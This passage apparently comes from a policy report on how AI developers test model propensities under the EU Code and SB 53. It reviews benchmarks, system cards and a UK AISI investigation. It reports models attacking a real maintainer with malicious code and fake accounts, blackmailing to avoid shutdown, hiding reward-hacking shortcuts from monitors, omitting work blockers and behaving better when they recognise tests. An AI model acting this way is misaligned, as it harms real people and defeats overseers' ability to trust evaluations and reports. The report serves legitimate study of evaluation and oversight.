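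By contrast, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, five months after the first draft of the Code had listed persuasion and manipulation among the required risks. The framework's first version, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has only three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

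OpenAI either has a tier for manipulation in a document that only the AI Office sees, or has no such tier. The public cannot tell which, and this is the same "null compliance" problem found in New York's hiring audits.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance document, so readers can compare what it covers voluntarily with what it covers for regulators.

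Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, well before any of these laws, and its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan.

When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation. By July 2026, Anthropic was describing the same framework as covering harmful manipulation too. The Code, which Anthropic had announced in 2025 that it intended to sign, can explain the addition because it requires signatories to assess all four risks. SB 53 cannot explain it, because manipulation falls outside that law's definition of catastrophic risk.

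Anthropic's voluntary policy, which it describes as its view of best practice whatever regulation requires, covers less than the document it writes for regulators. In July 2026, the policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for manipulation, which the regulatory document names. Because both documents come from the same company and cover the same models, comparing them comes about as close to isolating the effect of a law as public documents allow.

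The law added fairly little, though. Anthropic describes the compliance framework as a tiered system for evaluating "model capabilities" against each risk. Under that description, the company could place a model in a manipulation tier by measuring how persuasive it is when told to persuade, without checking whether it manipulates people unprompted. Anthropic also says it studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but it lists them separately from the risks in either framework.

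The April version of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months, has outsiders review, and uses to explain whether it should continue developing and deploying its models. The reports cover how harm could happen and how well the safeguards work, as well as capabilities, which resembles a public version of the Code's Model Report. But the February 2026 revision also dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to pause, and a fuller assessment is less useful if the company has weakened its promise to act on a bad result. The organisers of a critical statement from the Center for AI Safety cited this change against Anthropic in November, The Next Web reported.

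### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI is the only company in the table with an acceptance criterion for a propensity, and it gave the criterion a number. Its framework of 20 August 2025 treats the risk of loss of control as acceptable if the model's dishonesty rate is below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK.

MASK, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed, tries to separate lying from being wrong. It works roughly like this:

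1. The tester asks the model neutral questions to establish what it gives as the true answer.
2. The tester puts the same matter to the model in a setting that rewards a false answer, for example by casting it as a company's public-relations assistant.
3. If the second answer contradicts the first, the benchmark counts a lie. A model that is mistaken but consistent has not lied.

This test measures propensity because it records whether the model gives a false answer when it can give the true one. Every question pressures the model to lie, so the result is closer to a worst case than to the rate of lying in ordinary conversations.

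Even so, 1 in 2 is a very lenient limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model could lie 499 times and pass. In the same framework, xAI set a stricter limit of 1 in 20 for answering restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Applying that limit to MASK would allow 49 lies per 1,000 questions.

It is also unclear why half is the right threshold. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI did not tie either number to a threat scenario. Nobody has shown that escape from human control is unlikely when a model lies in 45% of these situations, or likely when it lies in 55%. A model could also be honest throughout MASK and still disable a monitor that was slowing its work, because the benchmark tests only what the model says.

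The institute found that the framework mentions safeguards such as safety training, system prompts and filters, but not how a breach of the limit would trigger or change them. If a model had scored 60%, xAI would presumably have had to lower the score before release. It could have trained the model further, or added an instruction to be honest to the system prompt and rerun the test. The added instruction might help in ordinary use, but xAI would learn little from it about how the model behaves when its instructions conflict.

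A result could therefore, in principle, have blocked a release, which most frameworks don't provide for with a propensity. But a model would breach the limit only if it lied at least half the time under pressure, and the company would then choose the remedy. This example avoids the second of the four signs of box-ticking in the previous section because it includes a measurement, but it comes close to showing the first.

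The legal incentives partly explain this. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, so committing to a demanding number creates legal risk. A developer can reduce that risk by drafting vaguely, as discussed earlier, or by choosing a precise number that almost any model can meet. xAI did say it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. It also deserves some credit for publishing a figure that outsiders can criticise, since they couldn't do the same arithmetic for a threshold described only in words.

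### Counting the tests in a system card

System cards give a rather different impression from the frameworks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, has six sections of safety tests before "Preparedness", the section on dangerous capabilities. Those six sections show what the company examines outside its framework.

Each lowest-level heading that names a test counts as one test. Headings that only describe training or summarize results don't count, and the three headings that divide one set of findings on monitoring count as one test. The three categories follow the definitions in the first section, so a test measures a societal effect only if it records something that happens to people or institutions. Refusals and resistance to attack have their own row because they are narrow propensities.

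| What the test measures | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and resistance to attack | 7 | Challenging prompts, users under 18, jailbreaks |
| Other propensities | 16 | Hallucination, deception about coding work, obeying warnings |
| Capability | 3 | Quality of health answers, evading a monitor |
| Unclear from the heading | 1 | An outside evaluation of monitoring |
| Societal effect | 0 | |

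Propensity tests account for 23 of the 27. One checks whether the model discloses that its search tool is broken. Another offers a "honeypot", a tempting forbidden shortcut, during a difficult hacking exercise. A third uses simulated company work to forecast how often the model will misbehave in use. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, contributed outside evaluations.

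The count is crude, because one heading may cover a single test and another a dozen. It also leaves out the dangerous-capability section, where headings tend to be broad. In the GPT-6.2 card, that section has seven evaluation headings, all about capability. If they were added to the count, most headings would still be about propensities, but propensity testing might not make up most of the work.

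Judging by page counts, OpenAI has put most of its effort into the propensities that bear on loss of control, and much less into those that would mainly harm users or the public. Alignment and the monitoring of the model's reasoning take up about 50 pages, including 12 on whether the model can evade a monitor. The test of how it responds to users in mental distress takes up less than one page. No heading in the six sections mentions discrimination, elections or persuasion.

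Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the remaining failures and signs that the model recognises tests. A company that treated the assessment as a formality would have had little reason to add these caveats, though how far to trust such tests is a separate problem.

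Anthropic's newest card looks broadly similar in outline. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), covers the card's sections on biological threats, autonomy, alignment risk, cybersecurity and agent safety. The card also has a section on malicious influence campaigns, which is the closest of these to the Code's risk of harmful manipulation. Its title suggests that it covers people deliberately misusing the model, not the model misleading people unprompted.

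The length of these system cards is not a reliable guide to their substance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) skips a lot of the content in OpenAI's card, remarking that it has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks exactly as one would expect. This is one reader's judgement, though Mowshowitz has read a great many system cards.

### Tests that led to a change

If box-ticking means learning nothing that could change a decision, the best counter-evidence is a test that did change one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a coding model released in February, contains a clear example. A coding agent can delete or overwrite a customer's files, and an innocent instruction such as "clean the folder" can conceal a command that destroys work. OpenAI handled the problem in four steps:

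1. It noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made.
2. During training, it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone.
3. It added instructions to the product so that the model would ask the user about conflicts before going on.
4. It built a new test of whether the model preserves users' changes, to check that the training had worked.

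The company measured a propensity, changed the model and measured again. Something similar happened in November with GPT-6.2, whose card has a section called "Blocker Deception". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's release announcement, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had stopped their work, such as a missing file. In response, OpenAI added instructions to its coding product, which substantially reduced the omissions, and still released the models.

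No law required either test. Paying customers soon notice lost files and unfinished work and are annoyed by them, so the Holmstrom–Milgrom model would predict that a company measures both problems without being required to.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card also contains a test that looks more like a formality. OpenAI ran its usual checks for disallowed content in conversations, partly "for consistency with our general practice", although the model was meant for coding rather than conversation. The company stated that it did not believe the results reflected real-world risk for such a model. It is hard to imagine a score that would have affected the release, and to its credit, OpenAI more or less admits this in the card.

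Capability results had much greater consequences. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber thresholds: professional hacking competitions, attacks on real web applications, and complete operations against a simulated network. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "High" level, so it treated the model as High and applied the corresponding safeguards. A complaint disputes whether it applied everything its framework required. When deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI counts refusals as successes so that they don't make the model appear less capable than it is.

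Anthropic restricts access on similar grounds. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

In these documents, developers use dangerous capabilities to decide who gets a model and under what safeguards, and they respond to bad propensities with more training or better instructions. This may be reasonable, because a developer can often reduce a bad propensity, whereas knowledge of virology is useful to honest users and hard to remove. But it means a company can report dozens of propensity tests without ever saying how bad a result would stop it from releasing the model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model would not move up a level just because it lied about coding work.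 The framework does require safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches the High level, and behavioural tests could help show whether those safeguards work.

### A framework written to fit the Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer might write if it started from the legal text. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, wrote the template as if it were a fictional company and left blanks to fill in. The August version follows the Code, and the November version adds SB 53 and marks which law each passage comes from.

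Propensities appear early in the template. The imaginary developer considers essentially the same propensities the Code lists, from misalignment to collusion with other AI systems, when it chooses which risks to assess.

The template's guidance on measurement mostly leaves out propensities. The August version suggests 18 evaluations and other sources of evidence for the four specified risks, and none of them measures how often a model misbehaves unasked. For manipulation, it cites two studies of how persuasive AI-written text is. For loss of control, it suggests testing whether a model can do AI research, copy itself or plan to get around controls, and surveying how much AI speeds up the company's own staff. Yet its sample scenarios include a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, and one that corrupts the training of its successors. A developer could describe these scenarios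 in detail without running any test that would detect them.

The November version states that developers should define risk tiers by capability, as the Code requires. One tier covers models that can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take an expert at least 40 hours, up from 8 hours in August. To stay within the Code, a developer has to keep adding higher tiers as its models improve, while keeping the lower ones in force.

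The only criterion that clearly concerns behaviour is in a tier for sabotage, which covers signs that the model is hiding information in its written reasoning. The tier for harmful manipulation is blank. Both versions quote the Code's definition, note that the developer should define a measurable tier, and then print "Risk tier: …". They list safeguards below this, such as a ban on manipulative uses and monitoring for propaganda, but don't specify what result would trigger them.

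METR's template sets out detailed tiers for hacking, weapons and AI research but leaves manipulation blank. It would be unfair to read the blank as METR's advice, because METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either law and says in the November version that it doesn't believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels. But METR is expert in model evaluation, so the blank suggests that companies without a public manipulation tier may not know how to write one.

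Some of the November additions put legal language into the template without affecting its evaluations. The template now lists SB 53's criminal conduct, such as extortion and theft, among the factors for choosing risks. A company that only filled in the blanks would end up close to the least demanding reading of the Code described for Lantern.

### How much of this the rules caused

The timing suggests the law had some effect. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold within weeks of the EU duties taking effect, and xAI published its framework 18 days after they did. Anthropic also wrote a document specifically for compliance. Its addition of manipulation to that document is the strongest evidence, because the document can be compared with the company's voluntary policy.

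Meta provides weaker evidence that signing the Code broadens a company's framework. It refused to sign, and in November 2025 its framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. This is consistent with signing having an effect, but OpenAI signed and had no public threshold for manipulation either. Companies also chose whether to sign, and those already inclined to broaden their testing may have been more willing to do so. Five companies are too few to separate these explanations.

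Comparing dates alone could mislead in either direction. The first draft of the Code appeared in November 2024, so a framework from April or May 2025 may already reflect the coming rules, and using it as a baseline would understate their influence. But the drafters also borrowed heavily from what companies were doing, so the law may have followed industry practice where Stelling and colleagues found five companies with a relevant practice.

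Behavioural testing has origins outside the Code. Google DeepMind had levels for instrumental reasoning before the Code was finalised. OpenAI built its test for destructive actions around a fault in its product, and when it revised the GPT-6 Astra card, it explained how the honeypot test related to an incident involving Hugging Face. As models take on longer tasks with less supervision, developers need to know whether they deceive people or ignore restrictions, if only to sell them. Developers would probably have expanded these tests without the Code, though it may have made the tests harder to drop.

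The rules are a more plausible explanation for why frameworks cover manipulation, because companies had shown less interest in covering it on their own. The rules seem to have had little effect so far on coverage of the societal risks that the Code leaves to developers' judgement.

This evidence is limited to what companies chose to publish. OpenAI might have a carefully measured manipulation tier, and xAI might have a stricter limit on dishonesty, in documents that outsiders will never see. Secrecy about weapons tests is easy to defend, but it is harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing how often a model invents news or treats job applicants unequally. Without revealing any tests, the AI Office could at least report how many signatories have defined a manipulation tier and how many have assessed any systemic risk beyond the four compulsory ones.

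## What existing tests of model behaviour cover and how far to trust them

The public tests that developers cite most often measure a few propensities extensively but barely cover the ones that matter for loss of control. Developers' system cards show that their own tests cover more. Even when these tests find no problem, the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because newer models often recognise when they are being tested and because a model may call an act harmful and then carry it out.

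### Sorting exam questions by the Code's lists

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compares six benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists. It excludes tests of coding and mathematics. Five of the six benchmarks appear in leading developers' documents, and the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, is newer. The six contain 194,955 questions, 59% of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

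The sorting took four steps:

1. The researchers turned the Code's lists into 13 capabilities and nine propensities, treating misalignment with intent and with values as one.
2. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, noting every item on the lists that each question tested.
3. Three language models labelled the same sample, and the researchers kept the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash.
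4. That model labelled all 194,955 questions.

Cohen's kappa measures how often two labellers agree, corrected for chance. It equals (p − q)/(1 − q), where p is the share of cases on which they agree and q is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two labellers who agree on 90% of cases, when chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.8. Gemini's agreement with the experts was good, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

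On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions were about hallucination, 31.2% about reliability and 17.2% about discriminatory bias. These shares add up to more than 100% because one question can count under several headings. Fifteen questions in the whole collection were about power-seeking, and none were about evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research or collusion between AI systems.

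The kappa values don't show that the small counts are reliable. A sample of 597 would probably contain none of the 15 power-seeking questions, so the experts had little chance to check that label. At least one of the larger counts also looks wrong. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very hard, mostly academic questions, and Gemini labelled 1,852 of them as testing a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, the same number it labelled as testing for hallucination. The zeros are easier to believe, since an exam is unlikely to test whether a model can escape its overseers.

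The main limit of *Bench-2-CoP* is that it covers only general benchmarks, not dedicated tests of dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission more specialised tests, often confidentially, from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Other specialised tests are public. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe cases in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as agents. A year earlier, they had reported experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a long assessment of loss of control and another of "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". *Bench-2-CoP* therefore shows how little a developer would cover by relying on standard benchmarks alone,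 not that developers fail to test for these capabilities and behaviours.

### How an exam can tick a propensity box

About 83% of the questions labelled as testing hallucination come from MMLU. They have this label because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. A developer that reports its model's MMLU score would therefore be credited with about 89,000 tests of the model's tendency to hallucinate.

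Multiple-choice questions don't test the behaviour that would worry an election official, which is a model making up information. If a question asks which body certifies a state's election results and offers four answers, a model that doesn't know still has to pick one, so nobody can tell from the score whether it lacks knowledge or tends to invent things. The campaign volunteer's assistant could simply leave out any news it hasn't been given, and multiple-choice questions can't measure how often it invents some instead. TruthfulQA, the one benchmark in the collection designed to draw out falsehoods, supplied only 738 of the hallucination questions.

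Exam scores also rise as models learn more. A developer's next model would probably appear to hallucinate less even if it behaved as before whenever it didn't know something. Prandi and colleagues cite research that found this problem more widely in safety benchmarks, where general ability explained much of the variation in scores.

The criteria for the "misalignment" label are even looser. Nearly all of the roughly 800 questions under it come from MMLU, and most test knowledge of ethical theories. A model can answer such questions correctly and still take harmful actions, such as deleting a customer's files.

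Prandi and colleagues also grouped their labels under the Code's four specified risks, counting hallucination and bias as components of harmful manipulation. On that basis, 88% of all the questions bear on manipulation, but only 642, about 0.3%, concern a model's ability to persuade or deceive. They conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure risks from misinformation and stereotyping, but this overstates what the exam questions can measure. A developer could use the same grouping in its Model Report's paragraph on propensities to claim very broad coverage, without having tested whether its model manipulates anyone.

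### An index of systemic risk

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, started from tests with a closer connection to the Code. Their Systemic Risk Index took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped them under the four specified risks and ran them on 18 models. Each model met each item in several forms:

- the original wording, which doesn't count towards the final score because the model may have seen it in training
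- four variations, which paraphrase the request, make it more or less formal, frame it differently, or ask the model to reconsider its answer
- a realistic scenario with a job for the model, background documents and some pressure to comply

The table gives results for five of the models. Higher scores are safer.

| Model | Original wording | Scenarios | Average of variations and scenarios | Worst case |
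|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86 | 91 | 88 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 88 | 84 | 65 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81 | 64 | 72 | 49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | 52 | 60 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 72 | 72 | 36 |

The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.7 Flash is the most informative. Qwen scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with the original wording but 24 points lower in the scenarios. A developer that ran only the published questions would have learned very little about how the two models differ when they are given a job and a plausible reason to comply.

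Worst-case scoring gives each item its lowest score across the variations and the scenario. This lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points. Part of that fall is due to chance. Suppose a model behaves well 90% of the time on every version of every item, and its lapses are random. It will behave well on all five versions only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, a fall of 31 points, even though no version is harder than any other. Running each version several times would help to separate the effect of wording from chance. The worst-case score is still the right measure for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep rewording a request, but the average is more relevant for a volunteer who asks once.

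The index was weakest on manipulation in the researchers' own checks. Two language models graded items where no fixed rule applied, and they agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.78 and 0.79, against 0.82). But when a person compared 96 rewritten items with the originals, 17% no longer tested the same harm. For manipulation, half of the paraphrases and changes of register failed this check. Each of those groups had only eight items, but a failure rate near half would make the manipulation results hard to interpret.

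### Combining behaviour with capability

The index also lets users decide how much a model's capability should count against it. The combined score is

score(w) = s^(1−w) · (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a general index of ability, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user sets. At w = 0 only behaviour counts. At w = 1 only capability counts, and the most able model comes last.

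In an invented example, one model behaves well and is very able (s = 80, c = 70), while another behaves worse and is much less able (s = 60, c = 30). At w = 0, the first leads by 80 to 60. At w = 0.5, the first scores √(80 × 30) ≈ 49 and the second scores √(60 × 70) ≈ 65. The order changes at a weight of about 0.25. Neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what the weight should be, so two analysts could reasonably rank the same models in opposite orders. Emmerson and colleagues included the slider to make that choice visible, which is better than hiding it in a single grade.

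The formula can also give its lowest score to the model that ought to be safest according to the inability argument. A third model that agrees to almost anything but can do almost nothing, with s = 4 and c = 0, would score √(4 × 100) = 20 at w = 0.5, the lowest of the three. Measuring risk as unsafe behaviour multiplied by capability, (100 − s) × c/100, would handle this better, giving the three models scores of 14, 12 and 0. The general index of ability is also a poor proxy for dangerous skills.

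The content of the benchmarks is a bigger problem than the formula. The weapons and cyber scores depend mainly on whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is a narrow propensity. The manipulation group covers a mixture of things, including how a model rates political leaders and how it answers a mid-century questionnaire on authoritarian personality. One benchmark in the group, DarkBench, does test for unprompted manipulation, such as flattering users or steering them into staying longer, and most developers' models did badly on it. The loss-of-control score comes from only one benchmark, a set of forced-choice questions about whether the model expresses a desire for power, resources or survival.

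Emmerson and colleagues say explicitly that their index measures neither systemic risk as a whole nor legal compliance, but readers may miss this. In their survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represents, and only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

### What a model says and what it does

Asking a model what it wants is a sensible test only if its answers match its behaviour, and an investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives good reason to doubt that they do.

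In July 2026 the institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the model went after a real software project that had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer, whom it described as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode to find out whether that mistaken belief explained what the model did:

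1. They took the summary of earlier work that a model relies on during a long task, as it stood just before the malicious submission.
2. They corrected its misleading wording and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
3. In some runs, they let the model carry on with the task. A simulator supplied the responses, so nothing reached the internet.
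4. In other runs, they asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 it still carried on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

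Most of the other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison frequently continued in circumstances where they said this would harm real people. But the result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in three models, all from Anthropic.

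Among the runs in which a model attacked, the share whose written reasoning contained any explicit thought about real-world harm ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of bad argument about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they couldn't see how Anthropic had trained the model.

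These rates are of little use for predicting behaviour in ordinary use, because the replay began at the worst moment of one hacking exercise, with safeguards switched off. The other models were also given a plan that Mythos 5 had already begun, which may have encouraged them to continue. But the comparison between answers and actions doesn't depend on the rates being typical, because the same model, given the same information, gave a good answer and then behaved badly. A high score on a questionnaire about power or survival is therefore weak evidence about loss of control.

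### When a model recognises the test

The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July episode was a fluke. It recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason models gave for holding back.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
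| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also showed more *evaluation awareness*, meaning that they recognised they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs. The newer models did so far more often, and this generally led them not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall in attacks is due to better training and how much is due to better recognition of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious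 Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point.

Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if it believed real people were involved. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend counting bad behaviour in such runs as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 was sure that a real person was simulated, so models with this belief can also behave badly outside simulations. OpenAI has found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, or 7,600 cases in every million.

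GPT-5.5's 0% attack rate is also weaker evidence of restraint than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it had met or expected practical obstacles, so its score partly reflects a lack of ability. A more capable successor with the same inclinations would attack more often, and the rate for OpenAI's models did rise from 0% to 7% to 32% over three releases. If a propensity test doesn't record why a model behaved well, people reading the results can mistake inability for restraint.

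A table like this also doesn't show how often a model would behave this way in deployment. In the institute's original tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the simulated exercises, it attempted the full attack in 60% of runs. The simulations began after several failed attempts at the task, which probably explains some of the difference.

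Good behaviour in one setting also doesn't guarantee it in another. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage by any of four models. Cyber Daily reported that three months later, the same institute encountered behaviour of an extent and severity that it "did not anticipate". Mythos 5 came out only in June, so this doesn't contradict the April result, but it shows that experienced testers who had just studied this kind of problem could still be surprised by the next model.

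### Training away the evidence

Developers often respond to a bad result by training the model further, which can spoil the test. Google reported an example in October 2026 from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

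Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage of Google's safety report in which signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs did, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

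Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although one small run isn't enough to tell how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

If a regulator had asked this developer to report how often its model admitted to taking shortcuts, the figures would have improved while the behaviour got worse. A rule that rewards low rates of visible misconduct could push developers towards this kind of training, even if no one intended to hide anything. It is safer to measure what the model did, as OpenAI did when it checked whether its coding model had preserved users' files, and to keep the model's written reasoning as a separate source of evidence that developers do not train against.

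### What an imperfect test is worth

Propensity tests are still useful. They had revealed milder forms of the July behaviour, but underestimated how bad it could become. Anthropic analysed four similar incidents involving other tests and found two recurring problems, biased reasoning about whether the internet was real and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Earlier system cards had described less serious versions of both.

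Developers also learn more from bad results than from good ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model would misbehave seriously in use. Its test catches half of such models and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

- If the model fails, the chance that it would misbehave rises to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.035) ≈ 81%.
- If the model passes, the chance falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.665) ≈ 18%.

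If models get better at recognising the test, so that it catches only a tenth of the bad ones, a pass lowers the chance that a model is bad from 30% to just 29%, while a failure still raises it to 46%. Evaluation awareness therefore removes most of the value of a pass. A developer that uses a pass to justify a release needs to show how often the model recognised the test. The AI Office has a reason to ask for this, because the Code requires test results to represent behaviour outside the test.

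### Better practice

The easiest way to improve these tests is to vary the setting. The Systemic Risk Index found large differences between models just by placing the same request in a realistic job, and the replay study revealed more by adding facts in stages than a single scenario could have. UK AISI has also tested models as research agents inside fictional AI companies, in 297 scenarios that vary the motive for the research, its method and whether it threatens the model's continued operation. Even with that many scenarios, the institute warns that its coverage of misaligned behaviour is limited and that the results should be interpreted cautiously. For the election assistant, a developer could vary how close the vote is, whether the volunteer is in a hurry, and whether anyone will check the post before it goes out.

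Searching records of what models have actually done avoids much of the artificiality of staged tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into real outside systems. That search missed some records, and a fourth case turned up in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, used a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

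Most of those records came from testing and training, so the search doesn't show how often Claude misbehaves with customers. Searching customers' conversations would give a better indication, but it needs strong privacy protection. An automatic reviewer that reads a model's reasoning may also miss misbehaviour when the reasoning excuses it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the incidents for this reason. The first search had already shown that a narrow search can easily miss incidents, so a developer that reports "no incidents found" should say how it searched.

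Outside evaluators help most when they can see what the developer sees. The UK institute had the models' full reasoning, which companies often only summarise for outsiders, so it could compare the models' words, reasoning and actions. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to examine Anthropic's incidents independently, with an option to extend. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) as it announced a pilot with OpenAI towards "embedded evaluations".

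That paper, which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research helped write, introduces a way to measure which pressures during training make a trait more or less common. Such work could settle questions that the replay study left open. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can see that it attacks less often than its predecessor. The evaluator would also need access to the training to learn whether it made the model more careful or only taught it to recognise tests.

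## How effects on people and society are measured

Even a perfect test of a model's behaviour would leave most of its effect on society unknown. Suppose a model called Lantern invents election news in only one routine campaign conversation in 100,000. Over five million conversations, it produces about 50 false reports. If each report goes to a different volunteer who deletes it, 50 people see false news. If Lantern posts each report to an account with 20,000 readers, people see false news a million times. Lantern's propensity to invent news is the same in both cases. The damage also depends on how quickly officials deny the story.

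Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, because a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that nearly all research on AI persuasion covers only the second step. Experiments are good for measuring how people respond to a message, but company logs and surveys provide more information about how many people receive one.

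### How persuasive a model can be

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. The researchers asked 76,977 British adults to rate a political statement from 0 to 100, talk for about nine minutes to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rate the statement again. On average, participants moved 9.4 points further towards that side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move them 15.9 points.

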